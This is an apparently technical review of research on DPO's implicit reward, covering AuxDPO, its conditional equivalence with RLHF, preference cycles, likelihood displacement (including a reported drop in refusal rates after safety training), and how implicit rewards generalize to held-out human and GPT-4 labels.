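Held-out labels might not expose the problem. If new comparisons come in the same uneven proportions, the learned reward agrees with 64% of labels. Even the true reward would agree with only 74%, because raters are inconsistent, so a researcher could reasonably take 64% as a sign that the learned reward works, although it ranks the best response last. Measuring agreement on each of the three pairs separately would reveal the failure.

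The example proves that such a reversal is possible but doesn't show that it is common, and a policy with one parameter is far more constrained than a language model. The projection result would also apply to an explicit reward model that cannot express the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues write that RLHF would have improved the policy in this example, but they assume that its reward model is accurate. The implicit reward still faces an additional constraint, because the same parameters have to produce both the score and a working language model.

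### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which relies on a limited policy having the same RLHF optimum for many different rewards. In the three-response example, adding equal amounts to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 does not change the best small change in θ, because raising one response lowers the other. AuxDPO gives each training response an adjustable offset and allows only combinations of offsets that leave the best policy unchanged in this way. The loss then fits the sum of implicit reward and offset to the labels.

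In the example, the offsets add 1.5 to responses 1 and 2. The implicit rewards become −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding the offsets gives 1, 2 and 0, which match the true rewards apart from a constant. This solution no longer depends on how often raters compared each pair. With a beta of 1, the policy's average true reward rises to 2.20.

The implicit reward still wrongly ranks response 3 above response 1. AuxDPO corrects the policy, but the accurate score is the implicit reward plus the offset. The offsets exist only for the training responses, so this sum cannot score new text.

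Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO and AuxDPO on three language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. They trained the models either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO outperformed DPO in all twelve comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 32% relative to the starting model with AuxDPO and by 14% with DPO. The same model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 25% to 39% with AuxDPO and to 27% with DPO.

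The pair comparisons report ranking accuracy, and the 39% and 27% come from answers that the models generated, so none of these figures measures the implicit reward. Another experiment varied the share of each model's parameters that could be trained. Accuracy tended to rise with that share, with smaller gains beyond 75%. This fits the idea that limited policies are part of the problem, but the evidence is again only about likelihoods, not the implicit reward.

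It is also unclear how closely the large experiments follow the theory. Many nonzero offsets can satisfy the theory's condition when there are more responses than parameters. But the 8-billion-parameter model had far more parameters than training responses, so zero offsets may be the only ones that satisfy the condition exactly. Gopalan and colleagues enforce it through a penalty, which still allows nonzero offsets. AuxDPO's gains may therefore come partly from the extra flexibility these offsets provide.

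### The reference model's own preferences

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO hides an assumption. In their view, DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Let the gap be the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. From the formula for π*,

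policy gap = reference gap + (true reward difference) / β

The assumption therefore fails whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the second term can make up.

The worked example at the start was such a case, with a reference gap of −20 and a second term of only 10. The implicit margin is beta times the difference between the policy's gap and the reference gap, so the reference gap cancels. The implicit reward therefore orders the responses correctly no matter how much more probable the rejected response is under the reference model. The assumption is needed only for the policy's likelihoods to order them correctly.

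Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour the rejected response, but less strongly than the reference model does. Every policy in this space therefore has a positive implicit margin, so its implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher even though the policy is undesirable for generating text.

They also estimate that the assumption fails on 45.5% of preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1. The exact figure depends on the scale of the rewards they used. Their average correction of 0.20 implies a true reward difference of 0.02, which would mean that raters pick the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. A more typical difference of 1 would raise the correction to 10, but the reference gaps have a standard deviation of about 47, so failures would probably remain common.

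Yang and colleagues' larger claim, that RLHF and DPO optimize different objectives when the assumption fails, does not follow from their proof. They concede in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of the policy gap. As evidence that the objectives differ, they start from the RLHF-optimal policy, slightly raise the margin on a pair that violates the assumption, and observe that the DPO loss falls. But the same change lowers the loss on any pair whose labels all favour the same response, whether or not the assumption holds.

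If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, raters sometimes disagree, so a larger margin can raise the average loss. With a true reward difference of 1, 73% of labels favour one response, and raising the margin from 1 to 1.5 increases the average loss from 0.58 to 0.60. If every label agreed, the same change would lower the loss from 0.31 to 0.20. With mixed labels, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1 regardless of the reference gap, and the DPO and RLHF optima coincide there. The proof relies on mixed labels to show equivalence and on unanimous labels to show a difference.

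When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows, a flaw that IPO was meant to fix. A flexible policy can therefore overshoot the true difference on any pair, including pairs where the reference model already agrees with the raters. This makes the implicit reward a less reliable measure of how strong a preference is, even when it ranks the responses correctly.

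Yang and colleagues' alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), makes things worse in this respect. It raises the required margin by an amount that grows as the reference model's probabilities for the two responses shrink. At the ideal end point,

implicit margin = true reward difference + γ × (1 / ref(chosen) + 1 / ref(rejected))

where γ sets the strength of the correction. The added term helps the policy to favour the chosen response, but it also means that the implicit margin no longer measures preference alone. Two pairs with equally strong preferences get different margins if the reference model finds one pair less likely. Taken literally, the term is also enormous for ordinary text, since a log probability of −100 makes 1 / ref(y) about 10^43.

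CPO did improve generated responses. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline's, was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. Yang and colleagues then made reference models worse by training them on rejected responses. Starting from these models, CPO scored between 24% and 28%, while DPO scored between 15% and 17%. A poor reference model can therefore harm a DPO policy's responses, but the experiment did not test whether it also harms the ordering of the implicit rewards.

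### Preferences that no score can fit

So far we have assumed that a true reward generated the labels. Suppose instead that three raters each rank three responses from best to worst. The first rater's ranking is 1, 2, 3; the second's is 2, 3, 1; and the third's is 3, 1, 2. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer response 1 to response 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1. The philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

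Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use these proportions in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show why no reward can fit. A two-thirds preference requires a reward difference of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08. But they must add up to zero, because the last step returns to the starting score.

If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best compromise is to give all three responses the same reward. The implicit reward would then be zero for each response, and the policy would stay at the reference model. These rewards would be the same if raters found the three responses equally good, even though raters actually favour one response by two to one on every pair.

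Uneven comparisons produce an arbitrary ranking, which depends on the pair that raters compare most often. If they compare responses 1 and 2 ten times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.29 for response 1, 0 for response 3 and −0.29 for response 2. This ranking contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs. The policy here can express any reward, so the dependence on comparison counts that Gopalan and colleagues found does not require a limited policy.

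Dong and colleagues also study how the problem changes with a model's internal representation of text, which determines which responses it can tell apart. They split the model's loss beyond that of a perfect predictor into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can fit. A model that cannot distinguish responses 1 and 3 has to predict a 50% preference between them, which causes an embedding loss. A model that can distinguish all three responses avoids this loss but has an agreement cost from the full cycle.

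Dong and colleagues extend the analysis to DPO and test it by extracting implicit rewards from policies fitted to artificial data, joke ratings and sushi rankings. As the representation became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which Dong and colleagues interpret as a tradeoff.

The split is sound, but adding detail to a representation cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a more detailed representation can express every reward that a coarser one can. If the total loss rises, the cause must be how the reward was fitted or restrictions on it. Deliberately making a model less able to tell responses apart would hide the disagreement among raters without making the score fit it better. Keeping the raters' labels separate would at least show whether a margin near zero reflects indifference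 or a cycle.

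## Comparing implicit rewards with the probability of generating a response

Mathematically, a DPO policy can give the chosen response a higher implicit reward and still be more likely to generate the rejected one. In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens and traced it largely to the reference model.

### Ranking accuracy in released models

They measured the ranking accuracy of 16 open language models on 1,000 examples sampled from each of six preference datasets. Most of the models with preference training scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, aren't comparable with the others because a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing achieves 4% of the time.

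For four models, Chen and colleagues also calculated an idealized ranking accuracy, the score a model would reach after perfect training on perfect data. This calculation requires data on how raters split on each pair, so they used Alpaca Farm, a dataset in which several people judged the same responses. The table gives each score twice, once with log probabilities summed over the response and once with them averaged per token.

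| Model | Summed: actual | Summed: idealized median | Per token: actual | Per token: idealized median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The first two models were trained with DPO and the other two with RLHF, so low ranking accuracy occurs with both methods. Accuracy based on summed log probabilities falls below 50%, probably because chosen responses tend to be longer and every extra token lowers the sum.

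The idealized figures are medians over a range of possible betas. For Zephyr, even the least favourable beta gives 90%, so the choice of beta doesn't explain the gap. The calculation may still exaggerate the gap, because the ideal model has trained on the test pairs while the released models trained on other data. The gap therefore includes ordinary failures to generalize.

The calculation also treats a unanimous vote as near certainty. If four raters each have an 80% chance of picking a response, all four will pick it 41% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, treating that vote as 99% agreement gives a predicted shift of 46 nats (units of natural logarithm) in favour of the chosen response, while using the true 80% gives 14.

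### The size of the reference model's errors

Chen and colleagues' first theorem expresses the ideal policy's gap through rater agreement instead of true rewards. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, then

policy gap = reference gap + log(α / (1 − α)) / β

where a gap is, as before, the chosen log probability minus the rejected one. With 60% agreement and a beta of 0.1, the last term is 0.405 / 0.1, or about 4 nats. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 10 nats, the ideal policy still favours it by 6.

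Their second theorem concerns the loss on a pair. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at most −log σ(βc). With a beta of 0.1, the two theorems give these thresholds:

| Reference model's error | Rater agreement at which the ideal policy ranks the pair equally | Loss at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|---|
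| 5 nats | 62% | 0.47 |
| 10 nats | 73% | 0.31 |
| 20 nats | 88% | 0.13 |
| 30 nats | 95% | 0.05 |
| 50 nats | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The last column is the negative logarithm of the middle one. To correct an error of 30 nats, the policy therefore has to predict the rater's choice with more than 95% confidence. An error this large can come from small differences per token. In two responses of 300 tokens each, a 10% difference in the typical token's probability adds up to about 30 nats. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the pairs that were hard to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

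IPO has the same difficulty. Its ideal policy shifts the log-probability gap in every pair toward the preferred response by a fixed amount, 5 nats when τ is 0.1. If the reference model favors the wrong response by more than that, the ideal policy still favors it, even though the loss is zero.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using three random seeds for each. In the Pythia run they show in detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mainly because margins grew on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

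Training can flip few of the wrongly ranked pairs and still produce an implicit reward that ranks every pair correctly. In the 2026 paper *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the reference gaps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of about 47 nats. If such gaps followed a bell curve around zero and training shifted every pair by 5 nats toward the preferred response, only 8.5% of the wrongly ranked pairs would flip, and ranking accuracy would rise from 50% to 54%. Reward accuracy would be 100%. With a beta of 0.1, every margin would be 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%. Real shifts vary from pair to pair, but the example shows that ranking accuracy can mostly reflect the reference model.

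### Summed and average likelihood

Meng and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on UltraFeedback and looked at the training pairs on which its implicit reward favoured the chosen response. On almost half of these pairs, the policy assigned the rejected response a higher average log probability per token.

We would expect a figure of "almost half" if the reward ranking and the likelihood ranking were unrelated. Zephyr's likelihood ranks 54% of pairs correctly on Alpaca Farm, so it would reverse 46% of the pairs that any unrelated score gets right. The "almost half" figure therefore confirms that average likelihood is close to guessing on such pairs, but it doesn't show whether the reward is good or bad.

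Summing and averaging log probabilities can give different ranking accuracies. In the worked example at the start, the rejected response has the higher sum and the chosen response has the higher average, so ranking accuracy on that pair is 0% using sums and 100% using averages.

The sum gives the probability that a model writes one exact text, so it is the right quantity for plain sampling. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalized version, the average. Meng and colleagues prefer the average because it is the usual way to rank candidate texts in beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most promising ones. They also object that the sum penalizes length, so when the chosen response is longer, a method that uses the sum as its reward has to inflate the probabilities of long texts to rank the pair correctly.

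Their experiments support the objection. For a SimPO policy trained without length normalization, the average log probability of held-out responses had a rank correlation of 0.82 with response length, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. The unnormalized policy wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.9%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary SimPO and 15.1% for DPO.

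SimPO's reward is the average log probability multiplied by a constant, so the two rankings always agree. That agreement is a definition and can't validate the reward. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show where it comes from. They replace RLHF's penalty for drifting from a reference model with a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading probability over many responses. The same algebra that gives DPO's reward then gives

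reward(y) = α × log π(y) + a constant for each prompt

where α is the strength of the bonus. This is what DPO's formula would give if the reference model found all texts equally likely. The derivation leads to the summed log probability. Çağatan and Akgün are explicit that length normalization and the required margin are practical additions that do not follow from it.

### Likelihood displacement

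Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy both compare the chosen response with the rejected one, so they don't measure how training changes the probability of all other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* for training that reduces the loss while the average log probability of the chosen responses falls. Since probabilities add up to 1, some other responses must become more probable. Displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, as paraphrases can be, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

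Earlier explanations for why preferred responses lose probability had pointed to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues therefore tried the simplest case they could, in which a model uses a single token to say whether it agrees with a statement. They first trained each model on the preferred answers and then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. The effect was less harmful for pairs with opposite meanings. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", "Yes" also lost probability, but the notable gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

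Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents the preceding text as a list of numbers, called the hidden representation. It also has a list for each token in its vocabulary. A token's raw score is the dot product of its list and the hidden representation, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training on a pair of single-token responses moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their lists have in common, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

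Take an invented model with two numbers per token, where "No" is (−2, 0), "Never" is (−3, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1). Moving the hidden representation by this amount changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +2. With a beta of 0.1 and the token lists held fixed, the result is:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
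|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 24% | −0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 0.4% | −0.33 |
| Yes | 5% | 76% | 0.27 |

The reward margin is 0.2 in favor of "No", the response the rater chose, and "No" remains more likely than "Never". Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy on this pair are both 100%. Yet the model now answers "Yes" three times out of four, and its implicit reward is higher for "Yes" than for "No". Catastrophic displacement therefore corrupts the implicit reward as well as the generated text.

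For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H be the sum of the hidden representations at each token of a response. Then

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

which is higher when the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES range. On UltraFeedback, the sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the log probability of the chosen responses, without exception. In the lowest-scoring sets, that log probability rose. How many edits it takes to turn one response into the other, a measure that earlier work had proposed, did not predict displacement.

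The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts even when it is trained to prefer refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better than other answers, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the declines on held-out prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never". Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and answers that complied became more likely.

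Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss does little to prevent this. Any policy that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it if we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same factor and distribute the remaining probability over other responses in any way. The preference data therefore do not determine which of those other responses gain probability.

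Another of their theorems assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. Under that assumption, a small training step should raise a response's probability whenever it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the policy predicts. The initial prediction is 50%, so a response that wins every comparison should gain probability, which would seem to rule out displacement. But a language model uses the same parameters for all responses. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it, as predicted, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained. When they took one step on a whole batch, many of the chosen responses lost probability, which they attribute to spillover between related texts.

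This seems to conflict with the experiments on "No" and "Never", where one prompt was enough to cause displacement. The results may differ because the pairs and the amount of training differed. Kim and colleagues took one training step, whereas Razin and colleagues report the largest fall over a whole training run. The worst cases in Razin and colleagues' experiments also involved tokens with nearly the same meaning. Similarity within a pair and spillover between pairs can both cause displacement.

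The losses are also uneven within a response. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) calculated the log ratio between policy and reference model for each token. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. Judging by their figures for Mistral-7B-Instruct, about 5% of tokens had log ratios below −2, and these tokens account for roughly two thirds of the average drop. Full stops, line breaks and "the" were among the most frequent of them. A response's implicit reward can therefore depend heavily on a few tokens that contribute little to its meaning.

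### Remedies and their effect on the margin

One remedy is to remove the troublesome pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses also prevented the refusal rate from falling, but filtering raised it more.

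Other remedies change the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the reward of the rejected response by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(reward(chosen) − f × reward(rejected))

As the worked example showed, DPO treats rewards of −1 and −2 the same as rewards of 1 and 0, because both pairs differ by 1. Setting f to 0.5 reduces the first difference to 0 and leaves the second at 1, so lowering the probability of both responses no longer reduces the loss as much.

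The drawback is a smaller margin. Yang and colleagues prove that one step of their method and one DPO step differ in their effects on the chosen log probability and on a smoothed version of reward accuracy, and that both differences are proportional to 1 − f. The signs of these differences depend on the model and the data. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, the term for the chosen log probability was positive on 71% of pairs, and the term for reward accuracy was negative on 82%. In full training runs, reward accuracy rose steadily as f increased from 0.5 to 0.95, while the chosen responses became less likely.

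However, when f was only slightly below 1, at 0.95, the margins and reward accuracy were almost the same as under DPO, while perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5 rather than 19.0. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the typical token in a chosen response was about four times as likely as under DPO. Two policies can thus have nearly the same reward accuracy but very different likelihoods for the same text.

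DPO-Shift also changes what the margin means. Its loss multiplies the rejected response's reward by f before subtracting it from the chosen response's reward, and fits that difference to the preference labels. The ordinary margin therefore differs from the fitted one by (1 − f) times the rejected reward. If the rejected reward is −2, the ordinary margin is too large by 0.1 when f is 0.95 and by 1 when f is 0.5. Whenever the rejected reward is negative, predictions based on the ordinary margin overstate the probability that the chosen response is preferred.

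Im and colleagues take a different route. They divide log probabilities by response length and add a penalty,

λ × (log(P(policy) / P(reference)))²

where P is the typical per-token probability of the chosen response plus that of the rejected one, and λ sets the strength. The penalty discourages any change in this total. They call the combination N-DPO and justify it as keeping the reward normalized. A language model's probabilities add up to 1 whatever happens to one pair, though, so it is more accurate to say that the penalty keeps probability on the texts in the data.

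On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chosen responses kept roughly their original likelihood under N-DPO, and the extreme tokens became less extreme. On the other two models, the average log ratio per token was lower with N-DPO than with DPO, at −0.48 against −0.30 on Mistral-7B-Instruct and −0.38 against −0.16 on OLMo-7B. The N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times as high, which may explain the larger drops, but these runs don't show that the penalty prevents displacement in general.

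When Im and colleagues raised λ from 0.025 to 0.1, average margins shrank modestly, by 8% on Llama and 11% on the other two models. Reward accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The penalty therefore has little effect on how well the rewards rank responses, but margins from policies with different penalties are not on the same scale.

Adding supervised training looks much worse in their comparison, where it reduced Llama's reward accuracy on UltraFeedback from 75% to 38%, which is below chance. A poor configuration may explain this, because an appendix reports a 93.5% win rate for the same method and model on AlpacaEval 1, while the main results report 76.4%.

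Later studies also found displacement, in newer models than Chen and colleagues had. But the newest model in these studies dates from 2024, and the models Im and colleagues used in 2026 have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger current models. The thresholds in the two theorems apply to any model.

### Both accuracies and win rate

If ranking accuracy or reward accuracy predicted how good a policy's own responses were, developers could skip generating and judging those responses. Chen and colleagues tested this for ranking accuracy with Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses to training prompts. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model's parameters had moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The test loss, which usually rises when a model overfits, was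 still falling.

Chen and colleagues then scaled the reference model's part of the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2 and trained a new policy for each. The two measures again rose together when the reference model had a strong influence and the policy stayed close to it. They speculate that too much emphasis on margins damages the writing ability a model acquires in its original training. The experiments cover one model and one dataset.

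Meng and colleagues found the same pattern with SimPO. As they increased the margin that the loss requires, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. SimPO's reward is the average log probability, so its reward accuracy is also its per-token ranking accuracy, and the result applies to both.

Comparisons between training methods look more favourable to reward accuracy. Im and colleagues trained the same models in six ways, including DPOP, a variant designed to keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling, and N-SimPO, which adds their penalty to SimPO. The table shows reward accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2.

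| Method | Llama: reward accuracy | Llama: win rate | OLMo: reward accuracy | OLMo: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.7% | 21.7% | 71.1% | 9.0% |
| N-DPO | 77.2% | 25.0% | 73.3% | 9.9% |
| SimPO | 76.2% | 26.7% | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| N-SimPO | 75.8% | 25.5% | 65.1% | 8.7% |
| DPOP | 61.9% | 15.9% | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| DPO with supervised training | 37.7% | 4.1% | 59.1% | 2.7% |

The rank correlation between reward accuracy and win rate is 0.83 for each model. Much of this correlation comes from the worst methods, which score badly on both measures. Among the four best methods on Llama, the one with the highest reward accuracy has only the third-highest win rate. Reward accuracy may therefore help identify failed runs but be too coarse for choosing between good ones.

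DPO-Shift gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.74 with f at 0.9 and 6.51 with DPO, despite DPO's higher reward accuracy. But the score at 0.95 was 6.44, and with Qwen 2 7B no fixed value of f beat DPO. Meng and colleagues had also found that MT-Bench is poor at distinguishing between training methods. Yang and colleagues also report better win rates against DPO when f is close to 1, but their judge compared responses with the dataset's reference answer and favoured closer ones, which helps a method that makes such answers more likely.

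### Whether a relative score should agree with likelihood

The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so one can argue that its disagreement with likelihood doesn't count against it. If it always ranked responses as the policy's likelihood does, there would be no reason to subtract the reference model's log probability. Likelihood also depends on many things besides quality. A two-word answer usually has a far higher summed log probability than a careful paragraph, and a common phrase has a higher one than a rare phrase with the same meaning. DPO's formula subtracts these influences to the extent that the reference model shares them.

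The reply is right about the pairs in the data, since even perfect training leaves the reference model's large errors in place. Low ranking accuracy therefore shows that the reward is no guide to which of two given responses the policy is more likely to write, but not that the reward fails to measure preference. Removing the reference model eliminates the disagreement between reward and probability, but the reference model can also help keep training stable. In Çağatan and Akgün's reinforcement learning experiments with Pythia 2.8B, every policy trained with an entropy bonus failed to improve on its starting point, whereas training with a penalty for drift from the reference model stayed stable at a higher learning rate.

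Disagreement between the implicit reward and the policy's likelihood does not show that the reward is a valid measure of human preference. The two would also rank many pairs differently if the policy had been trained on randomly swapped labels, because the reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Their correlation is also hard to interpret, because both scores include the policy's log-probability. Showing that the reward agrees with human judgments requires evidence about those judgments.

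The reply also does not cover catastrophic displacement, where training itself makes a bad response more probable and so raises its implicit reward. This differs from a good response remaining unlikely because the reference model gave it a low probability. In the safety experiment, no label favoured a harmful answer over a refusal, yet refusals as a group lost probability and other answers gained it. Using the resulting policy to score answers to unsafe prompts could rank some harmful answers above refusals.

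## Comparing implicit rewards with held-out preference judgments

Reward accuracy on held-out preference pairs is a direct check on the implicit reward, but it also depends on who chose the preferred responses and how consistently they chose.

### Labels from people and labels from models

People labeled four widely used datasets. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's dialogues between people and an assistant, and Chatbot Arena contains users' votes between the answers of two models. WebGPT has answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and the summarization dataset has summaries of Reddit posts. In UltraFeedback and Nectar, GPT-4 picked the better response.

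Much of the evidence that seems to concern human preference is based on GPT-4's choices. For instance, Im and colleagues found a reward accuracy of 75% for a DPO-trained Llama model on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preference labels, so the figure is a rate of agreement with GPT-4.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models with GPT-4's and people's judgments of MT-Bench answers. The twelve models that did best on its older test sets all agreed more with GPT-4 than with people, by 5 to 13 percentage points. Starling-RM-34B, an explicit reward model, matched 84% of GPT-4's labels and 72% of people's. None of the twelve is a DPO policy, and some are versions of GPT-4. The gap could also arise simply because GPT-4 is more consistent than a crowd of people and therefore easier to predict.

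### Annotator agreement as a ceiling

No score can match every label if raters disagree. Lambert and colleagues cite an accuracy ceiling of 60% to 70% for HH-RLHF and the summarization data due to annotator disagreement. Yet in their results, some explicit reward models reach 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 73% on summarization.

These figures are compatible if the 60% to 70% is the rate at which two annotators agree, because a good scorer can match a single annotator more often than another annotator does. Suppose that on every pair, a share p of raters prefers the more popular response. Then

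chance that two raters agree = p² + (1 − p)²

If each rater independently picks the more popular response with probability p = 0.8, two raters agree on 68% of pairs. A scorer that always picks the more popular response matches 80% of individual labels, because only the rater's choice varies.

If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible scorer matches a rater's label only as often as two raters agree. For example, with 40% unanimous pairs and 60% even splits, both rates are 70%. A scorer's maximum accuracy is therefore between 70% and 82% when raters agree 70% of the time, and between 60% and 72% when they agree 60% of the time.

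Accuracies on human labels look better when compared with the highest achievable accuracy instead of 100%. If that maximum is 75%, a reward that matches 60% of labels has covered 40% of the distance from guessing (50%) to the maximum, but only 20% of the distance from guessing to 100%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They started with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, all of which had some prior instruction training. From each model, they trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback. They then tested both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, with three random seeds for each combination.

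Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the implicit rewards were 76.7% accurate and the explicit ones 76.6% on data similar to the training set. On the other datasets, the explicit rewards were more accurate in all nine combinations, averaging 66.3% against 63.5% for the implicit ones. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was less accurate under such distribution shifts by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

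The explicit models lost about 10 points on new datasets and the implicit rewards lost about 13, so most of the drop was common to both. A developer who switches to an explicit model should still expect a large drop on unfamiliar data.

Lin and colleagues report accuracy on each test set for Gemma-2B. Each cell below shows the implicit reward's accuracy followed by the explicit model's, both in percent. Results on familiar data are in bold.

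| Test set | Labels from | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on Arena | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | **70.8 / 70.4** | 52.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 62.6 / 67.4 | **72.9 / 74.1** | 71.1 / 74.4 |
| WebGPT | People | 59.6 / 59.5 | 58.6 / 59.1 | 57.3 / 62.2 |
| Summarization | People | 56.5 / 55.2 | 55.2 / 58.7 | 60.6 / 62.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60.1 / 63.9 | 67.0 / 66.2 | **74.2 / 77.7** |
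| Nectar | GPT-4 | 64.0 / 68.9 | 68.8 / 67.8 | 65.4 / 69.7 |

On unfamiliar test sets with human labels, the implicit reward averages 59.1% accuracy and the explicit reward model 61.1%. On those with GPT-4's labels, the averages are 65.1% and 67.3%. Both are about 6 points more accurate on GPT-4's labels, but the explicit model leads by about 2 points in both cases. The choice of labeller therefore affects the implicit reward's measured accuracy more than the gap between the two.

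The table also gives little support to the idea that all human labels reflect a single preference. The implicit reward learned from Arena votes predicts GPT-4's choices in Nectar with 68.8% accuracy, but is barely better than guessing on the human labels in HH-RLHF, at 52.4%. The implicit reward learned from GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback predicts Arena votes almost as well as the one learned from Arena votes. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labellers, so we can't tell from these figures whether Arena voters and GPT-4 have similar preferences or just saw similar conversations.

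After Arena training, the explicit model's average lead on unfamiliar data is 0.8 points in this table but 3.0 points in the three-seed averages, so individual cells warrant caution. The few in which the implicit reward leads by a point or less could easily be noise.

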